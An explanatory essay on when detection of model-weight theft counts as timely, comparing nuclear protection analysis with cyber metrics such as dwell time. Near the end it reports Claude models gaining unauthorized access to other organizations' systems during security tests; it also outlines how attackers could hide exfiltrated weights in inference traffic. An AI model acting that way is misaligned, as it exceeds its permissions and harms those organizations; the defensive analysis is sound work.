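# Detection and containment deadlines when stolen data, such as AI model weights, cannot be recovered

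## Why does theft by copying change the meaning of a detection deadline?

Suppose one thief drives out of a nuclear plant with a canister of enriched uranium, and another copies a large file from an AI company's server. In both cases the alarm goes off ten minutes too late to stop the theft. The plant's guards can count the canisters, see that one is missing, chase the vehicle and take the canister back, which leaves the thief without the uranium. The company's staff find nothing missing, because the original file is still on the server. The thief has a copy that is just as good, and within minutes there can be more copies on machines that nobody at the company knows about.

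A detection deadline is the latest moment at which an alarm still leaves time to respond before some stated event. Guards who fail to stop the canister at the gate may still stop it on the road, so a late alarm is still of some use. Once stolen data has left, the company has little or no chance to stop it. So when people claim to have caught a data theft in time, it matters a great deal which event they mean.

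### What the thief takes, and from where

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by training the model on a massive body of data, which is expensive. The research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

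A thief who has the weights skips that expense. According to RAND, running a stolen model then takes only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words of text). Developers find the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is much less information and many engineers need to know it. A thief might also be able to infer it from the weights.

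Rival companies and states have an obvious motive to steal model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could wipe out years of technological lead. Many of a deployed model's safeguards are also built into its weights, so a thief could remove those safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

Public reports are a poor measure of how often model weights are stolen, because copying leaves nothing missing and a victim may not know of the theft or may prefer not to disclose it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier identified one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The two findings do not contradict each other, because a leak can happen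 without a break-in.

An inference server is a computer that holds a model's weights and runs the model on each user request. Customers expect the service to be online all the time, which, as RAND notes, limits how far a company can isolate these servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a bad case in which an attacker fully controls the inference server and wants to send the weights to a partner outside. Exfiltration means moving data out of a network without permission. The defender benefits because the weights are large and the server's work is predictable, consisting mostly of matrix multiplications and text. But users make an enormous number of requests every day, so the attacker always has a lot of outgoing traffic to hide the weights in.

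*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes much the same situation. The attacker has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot physically plug in a USB drive, so must send them out over the server's network. The weights' size is an obstacle only if something restricts outgoing traffic. Weight files can run to terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), yet copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

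Querying a model in bulk and training another model on its answers is a different kind of loss, with no single moment when the data leaves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of such campaigns in September 2026, and that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge as lacking factual and legal grounds.

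### Detection, delay and response

The terms used to judge an alarm come from sites that guard dangerous objects. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) technical guidance for nuclear sites describes a protection system made up of detection, delay and response.

Detection begins when a sensor or guard picks up something suspicious, and is complete only when someone has assessed the cause and judged it to be a genuine attack. Delay slows the intruder, usually with physical barriers, though the IAEA assumes that an intruder can eventually defeat any barrier. Response interrupts the intruder and prevents them from completing the act.

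The three depend on each other in a way that is easy to miss. Delay helps the response only if it comes after the first detection. A fence that takes an intruder ten minutes to cut is worth ten minutes to the guards if a sensor on the fence goes off at the start, and nothing if the first sensor is on the far side. (The fence may still put some intruders off altogether, which is a separate benefit.)

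Each part has a rough counterpart on a computer network. Detection requires monitoring software to flag odd traffic and an analyst to confirm that it is an attack. Delay comes from the size of the weights and from egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a network or server in a given time. The response may be to block a connection, disable an account or shut down the server. Response time is measured from the alarm to the moment the attack stops, so it includes the minutes or hours that staff spend checking the alarm and deciding whether to act. The IAEA counts the checking under detection instead. Either convention works as long as the checking is counted.

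If an intruder spends three weeks finding a way to the weights and no one notices, those three weeks give the company no time to respond. Likewise, a slow transfer helps the company only after someone notices it.

### Three kinds of loss

If the response to a theft of nuclear material fails, the state can still try to recover the material. The IAEA lists locating and recovering missing material as one of four objectives of a state's protection regime. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 110-24* explains that a 2005 amendment to the international convention on protecting nuclear material obliges member states to take measures for recovery. The IAEA's guide says that a plant's operator should confirm the loss with a rapid emergency inventory, search the site, and possibly continue beyond it in hot pursuit. Staff who find the material should secure it on the spot and then return it to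 a suitable facility.

This loss is *recoverable*, because the owner can end the thief's possession by seizing the object again. The attempt can fail, though. The IAEA's incident database holds 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material from 1993 to 2025, and in many of those cases the material has not been recovered, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Those figures cover radioactive material of all sorts, much of it taken in transit, so they are a poor guide to how a chase from a well-guarded plant would go, but they do suggest that the opening example makes recovery look too easy. IAEA's *Evaluation of physical protection systems at nuclear facilities* (2025), which covers how to assess a plant's defences, leaves location and recovery to separate guidance. So even where recovery is possible, a protection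 system is judged by whether it stops the theft.

A stolen password is a *revocable* loss. The owner can change the password, and the thief's copy then opens nothing. This works because a password is useful only on the system that checks it, and the owner controls that system. An alarm about a stolen password is fully in time if the owner changes the password before the thief logs in. A later change still shuts the thief out, but it does not recover whatever the thief has already taken. A revocable loss can therefore lead to an irreversible one, as when an intruder uses a stolen login to copy the model weights.

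Once a thief has a readable copy of model weights, the developer can neither recover it nor disable it, because the thief can run the model on other hardware without connecting to the developer's systems. A stolen fingerprint record poses a similar problem. A bank can stop accepting fingerprints, but the person cannot change theirs, and every other system that relies on the same print remains exposed. An encrypted copy is a partial exception, because destroying the only keys may leave the thief with data that nobody can read.

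Police can sometimes seize a thief's computers, just as they can seize a stolen canister of uranium, and it may be well worth doing. But the canister is the only one of its kind, so the guards know when they have it back. Investigators who find a copy of the weights have no inventory to check whether it was the last. Theft by copying is also harder to confirm, because the emergency count that would reveal missing uranium would find every file still in place.

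### The timeline of a weight theft

A theft of weights by an outside intruder runs through seven events. Several common security metrics measure some part of this sequence.

| Event | What the thief has gained | Metrics that start or end here |
|---|---|---|
| First access | A foothold in the company's network, such as a working login | Dwell time and breakout time start |
| Movement through the network | Control of another system | Breakout time ends |
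| Access to the weights | The ability to read them, for example on an inference server | None |
| Start of transfer | The first piece of the weights outside the network | Transfer time starts |
| Usable copy gone | Enough data outside to rebuild a working model | Transfer time ends |
| First use by the thief | A running model | None |
| Onward copying | Further copies, perhaps in other hands | None |

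Dwell time is the time from first access to the discovery of the intrusion. Discovery can come between any two events on this timeline, or after all of them. Response time begins with the alarm, so its starting point varies in the same way. Mean time to contain is the average time taken to stop an intrusion, but organizations measure it from different events. Of the intervals in the table, only transfer time both begins and ends with an event involving the weights.

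Real thefts will not always follow this order. An intruder who breaks directly into an inference server skips the movement through the network, and an employee with permission to read the weights begins at the third event. Onward copying may come before first use, because duplicating a file takes less preparation than running a large model. The transfer can also happen in stages. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt theft from protracted theft, in which an insider takes small amounts over days or weeks until they add up to a significant amount, and weights can leave a network the same way.

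The detection deadline is the time of the event the company wants to prevent, minus the time it needs to respond, so it depends on which event on this timeline the company chooses. Suppose an intruder reaches the weights at 1:00, a usable copy is gone by 3:00, and the company needs 40 minutes to respond. To keep the intruder from reaching the weights, the company needs an alarm by 12:20. To keep a usable copy from leaving, it needs one by 2:20. An alarm at 1:30 would be too late for the first aim but early enough for the second.

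The IAEA's guide describes three strategies for response forces at nuclear sites, and each implies a different event that the alarm must precede. *Denial of access* means keeping the intruder from the target, so the alarm must come before the intruder gains access to the weights. This is the strictest of the three because the company must recognize an attack before any of the weights have moved. *Denial of task* means stopping the intruder before the job is complete, which for a weight thief is when a usable copy leaves. *Containment* means keeping the material inside a boundary, such as the edge of the site.

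The file and the canister differ most in containment. A canister crosses the fence whole, at one moment, and the guards have either contained it or not, whereas a model leaves in pieces. If no part of the weights may leave, the alarm must come before the transfer starts. If the company can tolerate losing some pieces, the deadline is shortly before the thief has a usable copy, which can be much later. The attack model in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that part of a model is far less valuable to a thief than all of it. That assumption favours the later deadline, but it does not establish how large a part would be enough for the thief.

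The thief's first use or onward copying of stolen data could also serve as a deadline, but only if responders can still take back what was stolen or make it useless. For example, they may be able to seize a canister, change a password or destroy the keys to an encrypted file. They have no equivalent step for a readable copy of the weights.

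## How does physical security decide whether detection came in time?

Someone who knows exactly how an attack will unfold can calculate the detection deadline by subtraction. But the people who design a nuclear plant's defences cannot know in advance which sensor will detect an intruder, or whether any will, so they estimate the chance that at least one alarm will come early enough.

Under the principle of *timely detection*, an alarm counts only if it leaves the guards enough time to reach the intruder before the intruder finishes. In 1977, Sandia National Laboratories, a U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory, published a method based on this principle. It was still teaching the method thirty years later, in the form set out in the International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007).

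### The path and the race

An *adversary path* is the ordered list of steps an intruder must complete to succeed. In the course's main example, a saboteur breaks through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door, and then destroys a pump. Each step takes time and gives the defenders some chance of noticing. Both the time and the chance depend on the intruder's methods. For example, an intruder with hand tools takes longer to breach a cinder-block wall than one with explosives, but may make much less noise (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013, *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*).

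They describe the problem as a race that starts when the defenders detect the intruder.

In a made-up example, an intruder's path has four tasks and ends when the intruder has opened a vault and has the material in hand. Each sensor, if it works, goes off at the start of its task. The guards need 300 seconds to respond.

| Task | Chance of detection | Delay (seconds) | Time left after an alarm here (seconds) |
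|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 10 | 430 |
| Door | 0.7 | 60 | 420 |
| Wall | 0.8 | 120 | 360 |
| Vault | 0.9 | 240 | 240 |

A useful score for this path has to combine the total delay with the chance of detection, because either one alone is misleading. The delays add up to 430 seconds, comfortably more than the guards need, but the guards get all 430 only if the fence sensor works, which happens half the time. The chance that at least one of the four sensors detects the intruder is 0.997, but some of those alarms would come too late for the guards to stop the intruder.

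### The critical detection point

The analyst works backwards from the end of the path, adding up the remaining task time until it exceeds the response time, which is 300 seconds here. An alarm at the vault leaves only 240 seconds, but one at the wall leaves 360, so the guards arrive with a minute to spare. The wall sensor is therefore the *critical detection point*, the last sensor at which the remaining task time still exceeds the response time.

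The *probability of interruption* is the chance that the defenders detect the intruder at or before that point. The easiest way to get it is to work out the chance that every sensor up to there fails, and subtract from one. The fence misses the intruder with probability 0.5, the door with 0.3 and the wall with 0.2, so the answer is 1 - (0.5 x 0.3 x 0.2) = 0.97. (This assumes that the sensors fail independently. A power cut that silenced all three would break the assumption.)

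The vault has the best sensor in the building, but even a perfect sensor there would leave the probability of interruption at 0.97. To make the vault alarm useful, the plant would have to add more than a minute to the time it takes to open the vault, or get the guards there in under four minutes. Either change would raise the probability to 0.997.

The probability of interruption falls in steps as the response gets slower, even though the sensors work just as well. If the response takes 400 seconds, a wall alarm comes too late, so only the fence and door count and the probability drops to 1 - (0.5 x 0.3) = 0.85. At 425 seconds only the fence counts and the probability is 0.5, and at 430 seconds it is zero.

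The probability of interruption drops more sharply in one of the International Training Course's own examples. A saboteur passes through an outer door with a sensor rated at 0.6 and an inner door with one rated at 0.9. The probability of interruption is 0.6 for planned responses of four, five or six minutes, but zero for seven, because an alarm at the outer door leaves only six and a half minutes. The inner door's sensor never contributes because its alarm leaves only one minute. When the analyst adds a sensor rated at 0.9 to the fence outside, the probability rises to 0.96 for the shorter responses and 0.9 for the seven-minute one.

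Three details in the inputs can change the answer a good deal.

- **When the sensor goes off.** A door sensor might react when the intruder starts on the lock or only when the door opens. If every sensor on the made-up path reacted at the end of its task, a wall alarm would leave 240 seconds instead of 360, and the score would fall from 0.97 to 0.85. The course's worked examples use this more cautious assumption.
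- **What counts as detection.** The chance of detection is the chance that the sensor reacts, times the chance that the signal gets through, times the chance that the person checking it recognizes a real attack. A sensor that picks up nine intruders in ten is worth only 0.6 if the operator dismisses a third of the genuine alarms.
- **What counts as response time.** Besides the checking of the alarm, it includes calling the guards and the time they take to collect weapons, travel and deploy in large enough numbers to stop the intruder.

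An intruder who understands this arithmetic will stay quiet until the critical detection point, even if that takes longer, and then put speed first, because noise no longer matters. Rivera and colleagues describe an attacker who starts with stealth or deceit and then switches to a fast, open attack for the remaining tasks.

### The EASI calculation

The hand method treats every time as exact. An earlier method, *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption; Bennett, 1977), is more flexible and could run on a programmable pocket calculator. Its inputs cover detection, alarm assessment, communication with the guards, delay and response time.

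EASI, as Rivera and colleagues set it out, represents each delay and the response time by a normal distribution (a bell curve), with an average and a standard deviation. It also includes the chance that the call for help reaches the guards. The probability of interruption is then a sum over all the sensors on the path:

P = Σ (1 - D₁)(1 - D₂)...(1 - Dᵢ₋₁) × Dᵢ × C × Pr(R < Tᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the chance of detection at sensor i, C is the chance that the message gets through, R is the response time, and Tᵢ is the time the intruder still needs after that sensor. Each term is the chance that sensor i gives the first alarm and the guards then respond before the intruder finishes. Only one sensor can give the first alarm, so the terms can be added.

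Suppose that every time in the made-up path, including the guards' 300 seconds, has a standard deviation of 30% of its average, and that messages always get through.

| Sensor | Chance that the first alarm comes here | Chance that the guards then arrive in time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.500 | 0.86 | 0.428 |
| Door | 0.350 | 0.84 | 0.293 |
| Wall | 0.120 | 0.69 | 0.083 |
| Vault | 0.027 | 0.30 | 0.008 |
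| Total | 0.997 | | 0.81 |

The score falls from 0.97 to 0.81 with no change to the plant, and to 0.77 if one call in twenty fails to reach the guards. The hand method counted every alarm at the fence, door or wall as early enough, but the guards would sometimes arrive too late because they were slow or the intruder was fast. It counted no vault alarm as early enough, although the guards would sometimes arrive in time. Rivera and colleagues observe that with uncertain times there is no longer a sharp critical detection point, only sensors that are more or less likely to leave enough time.

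This is why an analyst using the hand method should not use average times. The course teaches students to take the response time from the site's security plans and to choose one that the guards can meet in a high percentage of cases, which is normally longer than their average.

### Stopping a thief on the way out

The deadline for detection depends on whether the intruder intends sabotage or theft. Guards must stop saboteurs before they destroy the target, such as a pump, but can still stop a thief who is leaving with the goods. The International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* therefore has analysts trace a sabotage path in one direction, from outside the site to the target, and a theft path in both directions.

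Suppose the thief on the made-up path needs another 180 seconds to carry the material off the site. An alarm at the vault then leaves the guards 420 seconds instead of 240, which is enough time to respond. The vault becomes the critical detection point, and the probability of interruption rises to 1 - (0.5 x 0.3 x 0.2 x 0.1) = 0.997. The exit matters even more when the guards are slow. With a 400-second response, the probability is 0.85 if the path ends at the vault and 0.997 if it ends at the fence.

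A plant can still ignore the thief's way out and aim to interrupt the thief before anything is removed. The course calls this a "more conservative protection goal", and it also makes the analysis much shorter. In the course's sample facility, an intruder chooses between a gate and a fence, then among three ways through the next boundary, and so on, for a total of 72 routes in. A thief can leave by a different route, so including the way out gives 5,184 combinations of entry and exit routes.

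Relying heavily on exit time is also risky, because getting out is often quicker than getting in. The thief may already have destroyed a barrier on the way in, and emergency doors open freely from the inside so that staff can escape. In one of the course's exercises, a thief uses a stolen badge, gets past guards, breaks into a vault to take fresh reactor fuel, and leaves through an emergency exit. The students have to work out how much the plant would gain by putting a magnetic lock on that door. The 180 seconds in the made-up example would need the same kind of scrutiny before anyone relied on them.

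### Denial and containment

Government policy has determined whether U.S. nuclear sites count the time an intruder needs to escape when they judge whether detection came in time. Like the IAEA, the Department of Energy distinguishes denying intruders access to nuclear material from containment, which means stopping them from leaving with it.

The Department of Energy's *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), a draft set of requirements for contractors, explains when denial and containment each apply. It covers special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which the department sorts into categories, with Category I the most serious. The draft requires denial where unauthorized access would create an unacceptable risk of theft of Category I material, or would give intruders the chance to disperse or detonate nuclear material, credibly threaten to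 do so, or assemble an improvised nuclear device on the site. Containment is meant to prevent the removal of smaller amounts, Category II or greater, that a thief could accumulate into a Category I quantity. If either strategy fails, guards must try to recapture the material or pursue whoever has it.

Intruders who can build an improvised bomb inside the vault don't need to leave, so the time it would take them to carry the material to the fence gives the defenders no extra time to respond. The same canister is therefore a target for both theft and an attack much more like sabotage, and the plant has to plan for whichever comes first. On the made-up path with a 400-second response, the same guards and sensors would score 0.997 for containment and 0.85 for denial.

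The 1997 document was only a draft, so it shows how the department was thinking but did not bind anyone. Later orders kept the distinction. The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) required protection measures for the most sensitive assets to address a strategy of "denial or containment", along with recapture, recovery or pursuit by armed guards. It also required the barriers around areas holding such material to delay an intruder long enough for a timely response.

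In August 2026 the department cancelled that order, though its terms stay in force in existing contracts until someone changes them. The replacement, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), is part of a move away from uniform, prescriptive rules. Contractors now develop protection strategies locally and write them into a site security plan, which a federal official must approve. The new order still requires each facility to ensure that nobody removes special nuclear material without either approval or timely detection.

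### Arriving in time and winning the fight

Interruption means only that enough guards arrive soon enough to make the intruders stop and deal with them. The guards might still lose. Sandia's method accounts for this separately with the *probability of neutralization*, which is the chance that, after interrupting the intruders, the guards gain complete physical control by killing, capturing or driving off the intruders.

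The system's effectiveness is the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability that the guards win the fight. If those are 0.97 and 0.8, the system stops about 78% of attacks along that path (0.97 × 0.8). It needs both timely alarms and guards who can win, because neither can make up for the lack of the other.

Sandia's course uses this formula but labels one way of applying it "now-discredited" because of where the two probabilities come from. In that method, the analyst takes the probability of interruption from a timing model and the probability of neutralization from a crude combat model based on numbers, weapons and arrival times, then multiplies them. The course used this shortcut because the proper procedure was impractical in a classroom. Analysts in the field would instead write a detailed attack scenario and run simulations of it, so that both probabilities describe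 the same events.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because the second is defined as conditional on the first. The problem is probably that the guards' chance of winning depends on how early the alarm came. On the made-up path, a fence alarm gives them 130 seconds to spare and a wall alarm only 60, so after a wall alarm they may have to fight before they are in a prepared position. Suppose they would win 90% of fights after a fence or door alarm but only 50% after a wall alarm. With exact times, the system then stops about 83% of attacks. An analyst who considered only fights after a fence or door alarm and multiplied 0.97 by 0.9 would report 87%.

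### How far the numbers can be trusted

The most serious complaint about path calculations is that the times used in them are not very good. Rivera and colleagues, who work at Sandia themselves, report that budgets and schedules often limit barrier tests to six repetitions or fewer, and that many have only one, two or three. Testers also get faster with practice, whereas a real intruder usually gets one attempt. Much of the data was already more than thirty years old when they wrote in 2013.

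Analysts have tended to assume the worst. One common practice is to halve the average time for a barrier, to allow for a very capable attacker. On the made-up path, this cuts the total delay from 430 seconds to 215. Even an alarm at the fence then leaves the guards less than the 300 seconds they need, so the probability of interruption is zero. The estimates for the same plant are now 0.97, 0.81 and 0, depending only on how the analyst treats the times.

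Rivera and colleagues object that this compounds pessimistic assumptions. If an intruder had a one-in-twenty chance of finishing any task in half the usual time, and the tasks were independent, they would finish all four that quickly once in 160,000 attempts. The distortion grows with the number of tasks, so the longest and most complicated attacks can have the least realistic timelines. An analyst can also change the result by splitting one task, such as blasting through a wall, into six smaller ones and taking a pessimistic time for each.

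I would not dismiss the pessimists entirely, though.

A highly trained team would probably be fast at every task, so the task times are not independent. Multiplying the probabilities of finishing each task quickly therefore underestimates the chance that a team finishes all of them quickly.

The usual remedy is to replace single figures with ranges. EASI does this for times, though its bell curves allow a small chance that an intruder's task time is negative. Rivera and colleagues propose using Bayesian statistics to combine a few test results with expert judgment and estimate a range of likely delays. With so few tests, the estimate depends heavily on the experts' starting assumptions.

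Another approach is Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates the attack many times with randomly drawn values. In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath ran 100,000 simulations for each of several kinds of attacker at a hypothetical nuclear site. They varied the detection chances, which EASI holds fixed, and let the critical detection point change with the attacker's route. For an attacker who chose routes at random, the probability of interruption averaged 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The choice among three statistical distributions for the detection chances made little difference. Spending on sensors was a poor guide to protection, since sensors costing about $28,000 resulted in a score of 0.98 in one case and 0.6 in another.

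A second complaint is that a good score on one path is weak evidence that the whole plant is secure. The course uses the lowest score on any path as the score for the whole site, assuming that an intruder looking for weak spots can find that path. Suppose the made-up plant has an air duct that lets an intruder bypass the wall in 20 seconds without meeting a sensor. An alarm at the door now leaves 320 seconds and is still useful, but the wall sensor can't detect an intruder who uses the duct, so the plant's score is 0.85 however good the wall is.

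Bennett acknowledged in 1977 that EASI's usefulness was limited by the analyst's ability to identify the attack sequences that matter. Sandia has since written software that searches a diagram of the site for the weakest routes. These searches are thorough but use a single figure for each time and detection chance. Monte Carlo simulations can represent a site more faithfully but cannot guarantee that they have found the worst route. Rivera and colleagues note that analysts often use the searches to pick out candidate routes and the simulations to study them. The weakest route matters more at some sites than at others. In Ozkutuk and Chirayath's simulations, an attacker with complete knowledge of the site lowered the score only from 0.86 to 0.83.

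Insiders are harder to fit into the method because they may not have to follow the path. An employee can have the knowledge, access and authority to pass several layers without setting off an alarm. When an insider helps outsiders, analysts following the course reduce the detection, delay and response figures that the insider could affect. Ozkutuk and Chirayath did something similar for their best-informed attacker. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.81 when an insider disabled detection at a layer, to 0.77 when the insider removed the delay there instead, and to 0.73 when the insider did both.

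An insider acting alone can reduce the probability of interruption far more. If an employee's badge opens everything on the made-up path except the vault, the first possible alarm comes with 240 seconds left, and the probability of interruption is zero. Counting the 180 seconds needed to carry the material out raises it to 0.9, so nearly all of the plant's protection against this thief comes from the time needed to leave. An employee who is also allowed to open the vault, and who takes a little at a time, may never trigger an alarm, and the plant may learn of the loss only from its material accounts.

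## What do dwell time, breakout time and time to contain measure?

Of the metrics that security teams commonly report for computer networks, dwell time and breakout time start when the intruder gets in, and time to contain usually starts when someone notices the intrusion. None of them depends on how close the intruder is to finishing, whereas an analyst who scores a nuclear plant's defences works backwards from the end of the attack.

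A company's dwell time, breakout time and time to contain therefore don't show whether it lost its model weights or other important data.

### Dwell time

Dwell time is the time from first access to discovery. Some of the best-known figures for it come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for clients. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers its investigations of targeted attacks during 2025 and gives a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and get their first access from the employer.

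Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, suggests in the summary *M-Trends 2026* that attackers have become better at evading defences. Both may be right, since the median can rise because all kinds of attackers hide for longer or because more of the cases involve the kinds that hide longest. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% in 2024, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. This change in the mix probably accounts for at least some of the rise.

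Victims also detected intruders themselves more often, finding the first evidence internally in 52% of the 2025 investigations, up from 43%. Outsiders alerted them in 34% of cases, down from 43%, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%. The median dwell time thus rose in the same year that internal detection improved, which hints that it is hard to judge defenders by dwell time.

Some intruders stay far longer than the median dwell times. Attacks using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days.

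### Breakout time

Breakout time also starts at first access, but it stops when the intruder moves to another system. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company whose software monitors its clients' computers, reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies that breakout time fell by about 40%, from an average of about 48 minutes.

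The first move matters to defenders because an intruder on one machine is much easier to deal with. Staff can disconnect and rebuild that machine. Once the intruder has reached a second machine, staff have to find out how many others are affected.

The 29-minute figure covers only criminals, not state spies, who may prefer to move slowly. It also covers only intruders who reached a second machine. An intruder has no breakout time if defenders remove them before that, or if they break directly into an inference server and copy the weights from there.

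Mandiant publishes a similar-looking number that measures how soon a second criminal group could act after a first group breaks into a network. Some groups specialize in getting into networks and then pass the access to another group. The median time from first access to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The attack itself may come later, because Mandiant explains that the first group often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in, and that the second group can then use them whenever it likes.

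### Time to contain

Mean time to contain has the least settled definition of the three. There seems to be no authoritative one, and companies that sell security products or training supply their own. NordVPN's glossary entry *Mean time to contain* defines it as the average time an organization takes to deal with a breach after detecting it, which may include fixing the weakness that let the intruder in. Other guides end the measurement earlier, once the attack can no longer spread, even if the intruder's software is still on some machines.

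Related metrics measure much of the same time. TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* divides the time after detection into mean time to identify, which runs until the team understands the attack and has decided what to do, and mean time to respond, which is the time spent ending the active threat. If staff spend an hour arguing about whether to shut down a server, that hour counts only towards mean time to identify.

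Mandiant, by contrast, counts validating the intrusion as part of containment. Its submission hosted by NIST, the U.S. standards agency, divides containment into collecting data from the affected systems, validating the intrusion and reacting to it. Corelight's *What is MTTR?* notes that NIST does not define a related metric, mean time to resolve, and that the clock can start either when the intruder gets in or when someone detects the intrusion.

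These choices can change the result greatly. Suppose an intruder gets in at 9:00 on Monday and an alarm goes off at 9:00 on Wednesday. Staff confirm the attack and settle on a plan by 9:30, block the server's outgoing traffic at 10:10, and finish removing the intruder's software and accounts at 16:00.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time to contain |
|---|---|---|
| First access | Outgoing traffic blocked | 49 hours 10 minutes |
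| Alarm | Clean-up finished | 7 hours |
| Alarm | Outgoing traffic blocked | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Plan agreed | Outgoing traffic blocked | 40 minutes |

For a theft of model weights, the useful figure is the response time, 1 hour 10 minutes. The 40-minute figure leaves out half an hour in which the thief could still copy data. The seven-hour figure includes nearly six hours of work that doesn't affect how much data the thief gets, provided the block holds.

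Two companies that both report a mean time to contain of one hour may therefore have very different defences. Rootly, which sells incident management software, advises teams to write down the start and stop events before they calculate anything.

### Why none of them is a deadline

Suppose one intruder spends 90 days in a company's network without reaching the model weights, while another finishes copying them 40 minutes after getting in, one minute before staff discover the break-in. The first intrusion's dwell time is more than 3,000 times as long, but the second does much more harm. If the company's intrusions shifted from the first kind to the second, its dwell time would improve greatly even though the harm increased.

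To decide whether either alarm came in time, the company would need to know when the intruder reached the weights, how long a usable copy takes to leave (the transfer time) and how quickly staff could stop the transfer. Dwell time measures none of these. Adding the time to contain does not help much, because the total still starts at first access, and the intruder may reach the weights five minutes or five months after that.

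Breakout time has a similar problem. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike observed in 2025, data began leaving within four minutes of first access. A company that planned to stop intruders within 29 minutes, the average breakout time, would have been about 25 minutes too late to prevent the first loss. It might still have prevented a complete loss, because an intruder can send a few documents almost immediately but could need far longer to send a full set of weights.

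Two other intervals would come closer to answering the question: the time from first access until data starts to leave, and the time from then until discovery. The four-minute case is a single observation of the first, and CrowdStrike probably chose it because it was extreme. The second is difficult to measure. Mandiant has seen attackers clear system logs and disguise changes to files, which makes it nearly impossible to reconstruct when data was stolen. Even good figures from ordinary breaches would be an uncertain guide to weight theft, because most files that criminals steal are much smaller than model weights.

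Two security teams with the same mean time to contain can also differ in how often they stop a theft. Suppose one team contains nine incidents in 10 minutes each and a tenth in 600 minutes, and another takes 69 minutes every time. Both have a mean of 69 minutes. If each thief needs another 60 minutes after the alarm to finish copying, the first team stops nine of the ten thefts in time and the second stops none.

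In a similar example from Rootly, five incidents take 81 minutes on average, although four of them take less than 45. If no serious incident happens the following month, the mean drops by more than half and the team appears to have improved. Rootly recommends replacing the mean with the median and the 90th percentile, the time below which 90% of incidents fall.

In the 69-minute example, the median helps because it is 10 minutes for the first team and 69 for the second. But it can also favour the team that misses more deadlines. Suppose one team contains six incidents in 10 minutes each and four in 600 minutes each, while another takes 50 minutes for each of its ten. The first team has the better median but misses a 60-minute deadline four times, while the second never misses it. The 90th percentile would show this difference, but it needs many incidents to be reliable. Rootly notes that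 with only five incidents, it is just the slowest one. An AI developer will probably have very few attempted weight thefts to learn from.

The fixed 60-minute deadline is also a simplification. Each theft has its own deadline, which depends on how much the thief has already copied when the alarm goes off. A team that always takes 10 minutes to respond will still fail if the alarm goes off five minutes before the copying finishes. The important measure is how often the team responds before each theft's deadline, which can't be calculated from average response times alone.

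### Which intrusions get counted

Dwell-time statistics include only intrusions that somebody eventually discovers, so they omit the defenders' worst failures. They can also make detection look worse when it has improved, because finding long-running intrusions that would previously have been missed raises the average dwell time.

In a made-up example, ten intruders get into a company's network. The security team finds five of them, after 5, 8, 10, 14 and 20 days, and reports a median dwell time of 10 days. It then improves its search methods and finds three more, who have been there for 200, 300 and 400 days. The median rises to 17 days, even though the company has now found eight of the intruders instead of five. A similar effect could have contributed to the rise in Mandiant's median from 11 days to 14, since victims found more of the intrusions themselves, but the medians alone are not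 enough to tell whether it did.

Incident counts can be incomplete, as a case at Anthropic shows. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models had done) and disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026. In August it came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. An average discovery time calculated on July 30 would have left out the January incident, which had by then gone unnoticed for about six months.

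Investigators have to work out when an intrusion began from whatever records exist, and these may not go back far enough. Kutscher notes that many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, while BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for nearly 400 days on average. If the logs from the first day are gone, investigators may be able to show only that the intruder was present by a certain date, so the dwell time they calculate is a minimum.

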